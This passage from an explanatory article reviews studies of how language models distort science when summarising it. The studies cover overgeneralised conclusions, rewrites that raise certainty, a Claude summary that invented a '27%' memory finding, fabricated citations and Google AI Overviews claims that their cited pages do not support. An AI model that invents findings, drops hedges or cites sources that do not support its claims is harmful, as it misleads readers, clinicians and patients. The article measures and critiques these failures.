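odds for the abstracts = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25

odds for LLaMA 3.3 = 89 ÷ 11 ≈ 8.1

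odds ratio = 8.1 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 32

ratio of proportions = 89 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.5

LLaMA 3.3's summaries were about 4.5 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, although the odds were 32 times as high. The paper's odds ratio is 39 because its statistical model adjusts for prompt, temperature and differences between abstracts.

The researchers write that the tendency to generalise increased "39 times" in LLaMA 3.3. Most readers will take this to mean 39 times as many generalised summaries, which is impossible. Since 20 of the 100 originals were already generalised, a model that generalised every summary could produce only five times as many. The figure is an odds ratio, which is close to a ratio of proportions when the event is rare in both groups. When the event is common, the odds ratio climbs steeply, because the odds are calculated by dividing by the number of exceptions,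 and few are left. If LLaMA 3.3 had produced 93 generalised summaries instead of 89, the raw odds ratio would have jumped from 32 to 53.

### The comparison with expert digests

*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short digests of new medical research, written by specialists for clinicians. It had covered all 100 full articles in the study, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare human and model summaries of the same work. The 600 model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo (through its API), ChatGPT-4 (three rounds), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

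The odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles (95% CI 4.22 to 10.71), and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' digests (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). The digests did not differ significantly from the articles. The ratios of proportions are smaller than these odds ratios. If 30% of the digests had contained a generalised conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

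The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages very different results. The odds ratio compared with the digests was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, between 3 and 6.5 for the three rounds of ChatGPT-4, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4, so the average mostly reflects a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

The news coverage left out some of this detail. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used 600 summaries, none of them from Llama.

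The digests are a demanding benchmark. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that specialists writing for other specialists may be unusually careful, and that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to hype. It is unclear whether press releases exaggerate more than model summaries do. Sumner and colleagues' figures for press releases don't cover tense or generics, and nobody has yet coded press releases and model summaries of the same papers in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't tell the models whom they were writing for. A chatbot asked to write as a specialist for clinicians might have stayed closer to the articles.

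### Is a broader claim a mistake?

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broader claim isn't always wrong. Scientists have to generalise from samples, they write, and members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them now, which a present-tense sentence can convey. They defend their method by arguing that a person who asks only for a summary should get the claims that are in the text. If a study's researchers held back from a general conclusion, they may have lacked the evidence for it, and the model should not draw it for them.

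Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that this standard is too narrow. Abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, and researchers routinely go further in the discussion section, where they explain what their results might mean. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the cautious wording of abstracts, but it can't show that they distort the evidence.

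This objection is fair where only the tense changed. Few people would say "surgery is associated with fewer cancers" distorts "surgery was associated with fewer cancers", at least if the summary still specifies the patients and the comparison. The dulaglutide summary is different because leaving out that the comparison was with placebo doesn't help readers, whatever the summary is for. The published rates count both kinds of case, so harmful broadening must be less common than they suggest, but by an unknown amount.

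The rest of Grawitch's argument is less convincing. He complains that the study compares summaries with the abstract and ignores the discussion section, but this applies only to the 4,300 summaries of abstracts. For the other 600, the models received full articles. The researchers compared these summaries with the articles as well as with the digests, and the summaries still claimed more than the articles did.

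It is also doubtful that scientists are most careful in their abstracts. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had one of OpenAI's models rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. This doesn't refute Grawitch outright, because Thelwall measured strength rather than breadth and relied on a model's judgement. Grawitch was also thinking especially of the social sciences, where the pattern did not appear. But for medicine, it suggests that judging a summary against the abstract is already a fairly lenient test.

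An overgeneralisation rate can understate how much summaries overclaim, because it doesn't count spin that a model copies from an abstract. A low rate means only that the model added little overgeneralisation of its own.

### Did newer models really do worse?

Surprisingly, the newer models, which the researchers tested in March 2025, tended to generalise more than the older ones. The best evidence comes from LLaMA. The researchers used both versions through a programming interface, with the same temperature and the same plain request, and the number of generalised summaries rose from 51 with LLaMA 2 to 89 with LLaMA 3.3.

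Overgeneralisation increased from ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-4o but was lower in ChatGPT-4.5, the newest of the three. When ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o summarised full articles through the website, the odds of a generalised conclusion were between 4.5 and 9 times as high as in the articles themselves in ChatGPT-4's three rounds, and about 24 times as high for ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalised summaries of the medical abstracts, compared with ChatGPT-4o's 65. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that ChatGPT-4.5 did better because OpenAI had released it only as a "research preview" and was still developing it, but this is a guess based on one model.

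Claude's numbers rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40. However, the researchers used Claude 2 through the programming interface and the other two versions through the website, where companies can add hidden instructions and choose the temperature. Either could have changed the summaries. The study included no older version of DeepSeek, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's results changed over time.

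Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether the means of access mattered and found no significant difference between the websites' unknown temperature settings and a temperature of 0.7. This is only partly reassuring, because on the abstracts, five of the six newer models ran only on a website, while LLaMA 2 and Claude 2 ran only through a programming interface. With age and access so closely tied, a regression has little data for separating their effects. The trend is well supported for LLaMA, likely for the step from ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-4o, and uncertain for the rest.

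A summary can easily turn a result about ten named models into a claim about "AI". *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts of papers evaluating AI draw a conclusion about AI as a class from tests of particular models. Utrecht University's headline about "most leading chatbots" has the same problem, and it is also in the present tense, which can suggest that the finding applies to current models.

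### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on models from late 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether the trend continued. The closest thing to a replication is an informal check by Grawitch, who ran the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same generalisations. Grawitch rightly calls this anecdotal. The only text tested was Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, which is about overgeneralisation and might well have made the models less likely to overgeneralise.

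Larger studies of recent models used different tasks and measures. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and combine them into a long report with citations. They looked for "smoothing", meaning a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents as a whole justify.

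SmoothScore, a method from Singha Roy and colleagues, extracts a report's main conclusions and uses two model-based agents to search the cited documents. One agent collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After the evidence is sorted by topic, a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (a fair account of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

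On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, as did 29% of those from the related model Luna. The rates were about 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. For two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu, they were 55% and 61%. These rates may be too high, because when two people scored 73 of the conclusions by hand, one of them gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had flagged.

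One pattern they describe, "scope expansion", closely resembles what Peters and Chin-Yee counted. In one report, a system wrote that a family of image-recognition models needs "substantially fewer parameters" and is less prone to overfitting. In the cited documents, these models took fewer resources to train only in particular comparisons, often had at least as many parameters, and could overfit more when data were scarce.

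Some smoothing may occur because the systems never see the qualifications. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and Luna 19%, relying on search results for the rest. But this is not the whole explanation, because giving Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents only reduced the share of its conclusions scoring 3 or more from 61% to 51%.

The 2025 ranking of companies did not hold in this test. Claude models stayed closest to the source in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but here they overstated findings about twice as often as OpenAI's models. The tasks differ too much to tell whether either company's models got better or worse, but the results do show that the 2025 ranking is a poor guide for choosing a model.

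Other results from 2026 also point to a problem that has persisted, without showing that it has grown:

- *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports that unsupported claims were the main failure in summaries of clinical trial records. GPT-4o, one of the worst performers in the 2025 study, had a broadly similar profile to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- According to *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. Asked whether an operation that fixes the shoulder blade improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that there were no randomised trials and still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". The researchers found this by reading selected answers, so they give no rate.
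- When Belem and colleagues had recent models reword scientific findings, most of the models raised the expressed certainty more often than they lowered it.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), the one study that looks for a trend across many models, examines a different kind of overstatement. Zyskind asked models whether a research question had already been studied. The models often said an earlier paper had nearly settled the question when the paper differed from it in several important ways. For questions from newly accepted conference papers, 34 of 43 claims that a paper had nearly settled the question were wrong. When asked separately to compare the paper with the question, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims, so they could usually recognise the overstatement when they checked for it.

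Zyskind also gave 22 models the same questions and papers. More capable models were better at judging whether questions were open when they had to answer yes or no (correlation with capability 0.65). But they also had a larger gap between how often they judged a question open and how often their ordinary answers plainly said so (correlation 0.81). This compares stronger and weaker models rather than newer and older ones, and it measures how clearly they report a gap in research rather than how broadly they state a result. It still makes Peters and Chin-Yee's trend more believable, because it shows that a model can get better at judging research while its ordinary answers become a worse guide to it.

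## Rewriting that makes findings sound more certain

A rewrite can also overstate a finding by dropping its hedges. Belem and colleagues measured how often language models change how certain the text sounds when they reword scientific findings and chest X-ray reports.

### Measuring a change in certainty

They call the problem certainty distortion. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change in a single rewrite is

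δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original, and a negative δ that it sounds less certain. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. Five invented rewrites about belorin, the made-up blood pressure drug, show how the count works:

| Original | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belorin may lower blood pressure. | Belorin lowers blood pressure. | Up |
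| The results suggest that belorin acts within a month. | The results show that belorin acts within a month. | Up |
| Belorin reduced headaches. | Belorin appeared to reduce headaches. | Down |
| Belorin did not affect sleep. | Belorin had no effect on sleep. | None |
| Belorin might interact with alcohol. | Belorin could interact with alcohol. | None |

certainty distortion = (2 + 1) ÷ 5 = 60%

upward shifts = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

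downward shifts = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

ratio of upward to downward = 40 ÷ 20 = 2

Rises and falls in certainty across sentences don't cancel out in the rate, so a model can have a high rate without exaggerating overall. The size of each shift doesn't affect the rate either, so changing "suggest" to "show" counts as much as changing "might" to "definitely does".

### A model as judge

Nobody has a reliable way to measure how certain a single sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave high scores to almost any confident sentence and missed further increases in certainty. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini compare the original and rewritten versions directly.

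The judge received the versions labelled "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the original. It reasoned about the signs of certainty in each, then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because a text's position can affect a model's verdict, the judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both verdicts favoured the same text but differed in strength, the weaker one counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as unchanged. Verdicts conflicted for 7% to 13% of the scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of the news-style rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them.

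To check the judge against people, the researchers recruited US adults with at least an undergraduate degree and kept 129 of them after quality checks. Each compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average person, whose own answers were left out of the consensus for that comparison. (The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.)

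The judge is therefore a better guide to the consensus than one randomly chosen person, but this is easy to achieve because, for many pairs, people don't agree on whether the certainty changed. Agreement among the participants was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they had all passed a screening test by siding with the majority on at least four of five examples.

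In an earlier test, the judge used a simpler prompt to compare 300 pairs of texts in which the intended change in certainty was known. It correctly identified 99 of 100 reductions and 91 of 100 increases. But it also found a difference in 13 of the 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, reporting an increase in nine of them. Some of the shifts reported in the main study are probably false alarms of this kind.

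### How often five models changed the certainty

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them tentative and half confident. Five fairly small or older models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and the X-ray sentences in simpler language for patients.

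The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the expressed certainty. The last two columns give the ratio of upward to downward shifts, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, patient | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
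| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it on both the science and the X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty more often than it lowered it, but only on the X-ray sentences. Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the science sentences and lowered it more often on the X-ray sentences.

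Very tentative sentences have more room to become certain than to become more tentative, so a mostly tentative sample could produce this lean by itself. To rule this out, the researchers ranked the originals by certainty and compared equal-sized groups from the two ends. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative findings but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude and Gemini made about a fifth of the most confident findings sound even more certain.

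Most of the shifts behind the 75% figure for news-style rewrites were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the rate fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

The rates also depend on the judge. One of the older classifiers detected shifts in certainty in 29% to 42% of the news rewrites. These lower rates are unsurprising because that classifier has trouble detecting increases. The two methods' disagreement about Llama is harder to explain. According to GPT-5.4 mini, Llama mostly lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences, but the classifier found that 11.8% of its X-ray paraphrases became more certain and only 1.2% became less certain. Both methods support a general tendency towards greater certainty, but the evidence for the direction of any one model's shift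 is weaker.

Belem and colleagues suggest that the rates are lower for X-rays because models were trained on many general scientific claims and reuse familiar phrasings, which they can't do for an observation about one patient. But the difference may come partly from the prompts. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which pushes models to replace "may" and "suggests". The X-ray paraphrasing prompt had no such instruction, and the patient prompt required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. An experiment with matching prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the field.

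### The words that change

The simplest change replaces a tentative verb with a definite one. One paper reported that workplace culture and peer influence "appears to be" significant in decisions about antibiotics. Claude's paraphrase was that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Another paper suggested that the happiness response to having a child "may be strongest" the first time, which Gemini changed to "is strongest".

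Other changes make the evidence sound stronger. Researchers wrote "We show" that a single meal had a lasting effect, and Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it. In a more serious case, a study of older women with diabetes concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat. Claude wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" it, presenting an expected benefit as a measured one.

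Rewriting a finding as news can introduce words that make it sound more certain. One finding began "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote instead that scientists or researchers "have discovered" the effect. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that", and it had the lowest rate of the five models on news rewriting. Rewriting can also weaken a claim. When researchers praised the "remarkable efficacy" of a drug delivery system, Claude's news version said only that it "shows promise".

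A model may drop hedges when it shortens a sentence, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But shortening is only part of the cause, because several models still raised the certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

Models have trouble choosing words for uncertainty even when they have the numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and a fixed list of phrases to describe them, such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain". The models usually picked the same phrase for the same numbers, but the phrases often ranked the predictions in a different order from the numbers, especially for uncertainty.

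### Rewriting the same text again and again

A researcher might use a chatbot to polish an abstract, a press officer to turn it into a press release, and a reader to simplify the resulting news story. Belem and colleagues imitated this repeated rewriting by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings came at the first rewriting pass, after which the rates levelled off, but the share of X-ray sentences made more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. The share made less certain stayed nearly flat, below 15% for every model except Llama.

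One X-ray sentence originally described what "could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and eventually they "are present". Each change is small, but the model is given only the latest version, so it can't restore a doubt that an earlier rewrite removed. Once an X-ray sentence had become more certain than the original, later rewrites rarely reversed the change.

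The X-ray sentences may have kept drifting because they started with more expressions of uncertainty, 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. The gap is partly due to sampling, since the researchers deliberately chose tentative sentences for half of the X-ray set. Ordinary X-ray reports mostly describe what is visible, so they would probably drift less. Nobody has run the same chain with human writers, so it's unclear whether people would do better.

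### Larger models and longer texts

Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. In news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7, the largest of the three. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 69.5%, was only slightly better than Flash-Lite. The full GPT-5.4 model, at 46.1%, was no better than GPT-5.4 nano.

GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%. It distorted certainty about as often as the smallest model in its family, but mostly by making findings sound less certain than the researchers did. Opus 4.7, by contrast, raised certainty in 31.7% of its rewrites and lowered it in 24%. The study doesn't cover the newer models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released.

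Few people ask a chatbot to reword a single sentence, so the researchers also had the five original models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. The abstracts dated from 2020, before chatbots could have helped to write them. The judge matched the claims in each output with those in the abstract and compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, a smaller share than in the single-sentence tasks, but the changes were far more one-sided. Increases outnumbered decreases by about three to one for GPT-5.4 nano and eleven to one for Claude Haiku 4.5.

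These tasks are closer to what students and journalists do, so the strong tendency to make findings sound more certain is more worrying than the higher rates for single sentences. The evidence for it is also weaker, because nobody has checked this version of the judge against human readers. On full X-ray findings, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed.

### Fewer hedges in published abstracts

Researchers use the same models to draft and polish papers, so the scientific literature might also show a loss of hedges. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) looked for this loss in 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted ten hedging words, including "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely", in abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT.

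Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Hedges fell at both conferences that had papers from before and after the release, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed in frequency.

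Jang and colleagues argue that changing norms in the field would have increased assertive words too, so a drop in hedges without that increase points to language models. This reasoning is weak, since researchers could easily start avoiding "may" without using "prove" more often. Hedges may also have been becoming rarer already, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't show. Thelwall cites a count of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* in which hedging declined between 1997 and 2021, mostly before chatbots existed.

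*Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (Sanger and Maurer, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares abstracts from the same years. It analysed 149,452 abstracts published since 2000 and flagged an abstract as probably influenced by a language model if it contained at least four terms from a list of words whose use had jumped after 2022, such as "enhance" and "underscore". This flagged 18.8% of the abstracts from 2025, but under 2% in every year before 2023.

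Hedging dropped sharply from about 2024, mostly in the flagged abstracts, as one would expect if models were removing the hedges. But Sanger and Maurer had no record of who had used a model, and authors who like words such as "enhance" may also hedge less. Hedging fell slightly in the other abstracts too, perhaps because some of them were also written with a model but had too few of the telltale words to be flagged.

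The pattern does not hold across all of science. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They estimated the trend in each feature before November 2022 and tested whether it changed direction or speed afterwards, so a decline already under way would not count as new.

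The trend in hedging shifted downward from its earlier course in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, and upward in medicine. Medical abstracts also used more words expressing certainty than the earlier trend predicted, so they did not simply become more cautious. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that there was no universal shift towards assertiveness, and they don't attribute any of the changes to language models.

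Judging by these studies, machine-learning abstracts probably hedge less now than they did before 2022, and language models are plausibly part of the reason. The studies don't show that the abstracts overclaim, because some of the lost hedges may have been unnecessary, and we can't tell those from hedges that reflected real doubt by counting words.

### Confidence inherited from the abstract

Even a faithful rewrite repeats any overconfidence in its source. This matters most when the model has only the abstract, as often happens when the paper is behind a paywall. Thelwall compared abstracts with later sections in eight journals from one publisher, MDPI. In six, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain what might be wrong with their results. A model that read only the abstract would miss those caveats.

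Thelwall inferred this risk but did not test it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which rated the claims, received the whole paper and never had to answer a question from the abstract alone.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct experimental evidence. It used 30 abstracts that gave a favourable account of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no statistically significant benefit on its main outcomes. It paired each with a version that other researchers had rewritten without the spin. In one pair, the original concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the rewrite that it "was not more effective".

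Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment in each abstract was to benefit patients. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, human experts had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Spin raised the ratings of all 22 models by more than that, even those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could tell whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time when asked.

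Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts changed more than the tone. The one in the example also added results on deaths and on how long patients stayed on treatment, neither of which favoured the new drug. A model that lowered its rating was therefore responding to evidence as well as wording. But the experts read the same additions and changed their ratings less.

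The spin also remained when the models wrote plain-language summaries at the reading level of a 10- or 11-year-old. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their scores were on average 2.5 to 4.3 points out of 10 higher when the original abstract had contained spin. The gap depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. All three raters were among the models that spin had swayed, and no person rated the summaries, so the experiment shows that spin can remain in a summary but not how strongly it would affect a patient.

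## Invented findings, missing context and citations that do not support the text

Language models invent findings as well as overstating real ones. Sam Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude's summary included the false claim that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, and it also got the year wrong. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and one for refugees and asylum seekers. They then analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative and did not measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

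Illingworth writes that a number like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked". This is a reasonable inference with human writers, because someone who half remembers a study writes "improves memory" or "by about a quarter", and an exact figure usually means that the writer has looked at a table of results. A language model produces the figure the same way it produces the words around it, by predicting what fits. Summaries of experiments often include percentages, so the model can write "27%" with no more evidence than it would need to write "substantially". A gain of 27% is also large enough to interest readers without making them suspicious, as a gain of 270% might.

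Illingworth doesn't specify whether Claude had the full paper or only its title, so it either failed to use the text it was given or, in a more familiar failure, guessed from memory. One anecdote can't show how common such inventions are, and Illingworth's impression is that models have improved. They have almost stopped giving him references that don't exist. He now sees them claim too much for a real source or present one of the researchers' stated limitations as a key finding.

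### ChatGPT as a press officer

Missing information can be harder to notice than a false number, because readers see nothing to doubt. It was a recurring fault in a year-long test of whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, could write news briefs for the press team of the journal *Science*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science* and its sister journals, sends reporters a weekly package of these briefs, each 250 to 350 words long. Abigail Eisenstadt, a senior writer on the team, led the test, which began around December 2023. AAAS published the results in September 2025, and Eisenstadt discussed them in two interviews, The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025) and Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*.

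Each week the writers nominated two papers they had already covered, about 64 over the year. ChatGPT wrote three summaries of each paper: one in general terms for lay readers, one in more precise terms, and one following the team's own template. The writer of the original brief then scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and on whether they could go into the package. The averages all fell between 2 and 3. Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl that this was "not too bad", but said that fixing the summaries would have taken more editing than they were worth.

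Eisenstadt said ChatGPT could "transcribe" a study but not "translate" it. It restated the findings in simpler words without explaining what they meant or how they fitted with earlier research. When the team gave it two papers to cover in one brief, it wrote about only one. It called results "groundbreaking" so often that the team changed the prompt to forbid the word.

Eisenstadt was most alarmed that ChatGPT confused correlation with cause. A paper in *Science Advances* reported a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, but the correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", among others. The study doesn't support this causal claim. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that an editor would have to read the whole paper to catch the mistake. A few briefs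 were much less accurate. One led a writer to ask whether ChatGPT had received the right paper, and another started discussing bacteria in the brain.

ChatGPT did well on review articles and on perspectives, in which a researcher comments on a field. Eisenstadt says this is because a human had already done the translating, so the model only had to transcribe it. This is plausible, and it suggests that a chatbot's summary of a good review may be more reliable than its summary of a single new study.

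The trial was informal, and Eisenstadt acknowledges its weaknesses. The judges knew which brief was ChatGPT's, and they were assessing a tool that people said might replace them. She chose them anyway because someone who hasn't read the paper can't tell when a brief omits the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. Most readers of science news are in that position. The writers also nominated some papers because they were technical or controversial, and the prompts were basic and included no sample briefs. The scores combine accuracy with house style, so we can't tell from them how many briefs contained a false statement.

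The models were also from the GPT-4 generation, before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the Grammar Girl interview, Eisenstadt and the host discussed a much larger OpenAI study that used newer models and expert-written prompts. Graders in that study rated Claude's work as good as or better than the professionals' work 47.5% of the time. The study covered 44 occupations and didn't report science writing separately, so it doesn't show whether a current model would do better on the AAAS task. The team has no plans to repeat the trial.

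### How a citation can fail

A citation gives the reader something to check, but it can fail in several ways. Suppose a chatbot writes that belorin, the invented blood pressure drug, "lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes", and adds a reference. The cited paper might not exist, or it might be a real paper on something else, such as how to diagnose hypertension. It might also be the belorin trial itself, which measured blood pressure but didn't count strokes, and so supports only the claim about blood pressure.

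A title search, which software can run, will expose the nonexistent paper in seconds. Someone has to read at least the abstract to rule out the irrelevant paper. Partial support is the hardest to catch, because a reader who opens the trial will see that it covers belorin and blood pressure and may stop there. Even a source that supports the whole claim can be the wrong one to rely on if it is out of date or covers different patients. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that citations, as usually displayed, often establish only that a source exists, and sometimes don't establish even that.

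Recent models still invent references when answering medical questions. When asked about the skin condition rosacea, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18.2% to 50.0% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10.0% to 58.3%, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, published in August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves readers with no sources to check.

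*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, from January 2026, found that GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedics exam, but that a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened even when the answer was right and the reasoning sound. In those cases GPT-5 can't have got the answer from the reference, so the reference was of little use as evidence.

*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (February 2026), by contrast, found no invented sources in answers from ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a medical chatbot called Docus, though some links were broken or irrelevant. These models are older than the ones in the rosacea study, so newer models don't necessarily invent fewer references. The subject may matter more than the model's age, since reputable organisations publish a great deal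 about this vaccine.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements attached to them, not just whether the sources existed. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a valid link did not ensure that the source fully supported the answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews probably contain the most widely read citations by a language model. A version of Gemini writes these summaries from web pages, and Google places them above its search results. More than 2 billion people see them, by Google's count. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. They used another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the text into 98,020 claims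 and compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for best original screenplay |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
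| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. Counting the vaguely supported claims as failures too would raise the figure to 15.4%. The share of claims that lacked support was lower for science (8.2%) and health (5.2%). However, these were trending searches, so they leaned towards the news (a crewed Moon mission launched during the study), and the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews.

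A claim that no cited page mentions may still be true, so the 11% is not an error rate. AXS, for example, may well sell Coachella tickets. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers couldn't collect posts from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which Overviews often cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Cited weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The checking model seems reliable. People who reviewed 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98, and both mistakes favored Google.

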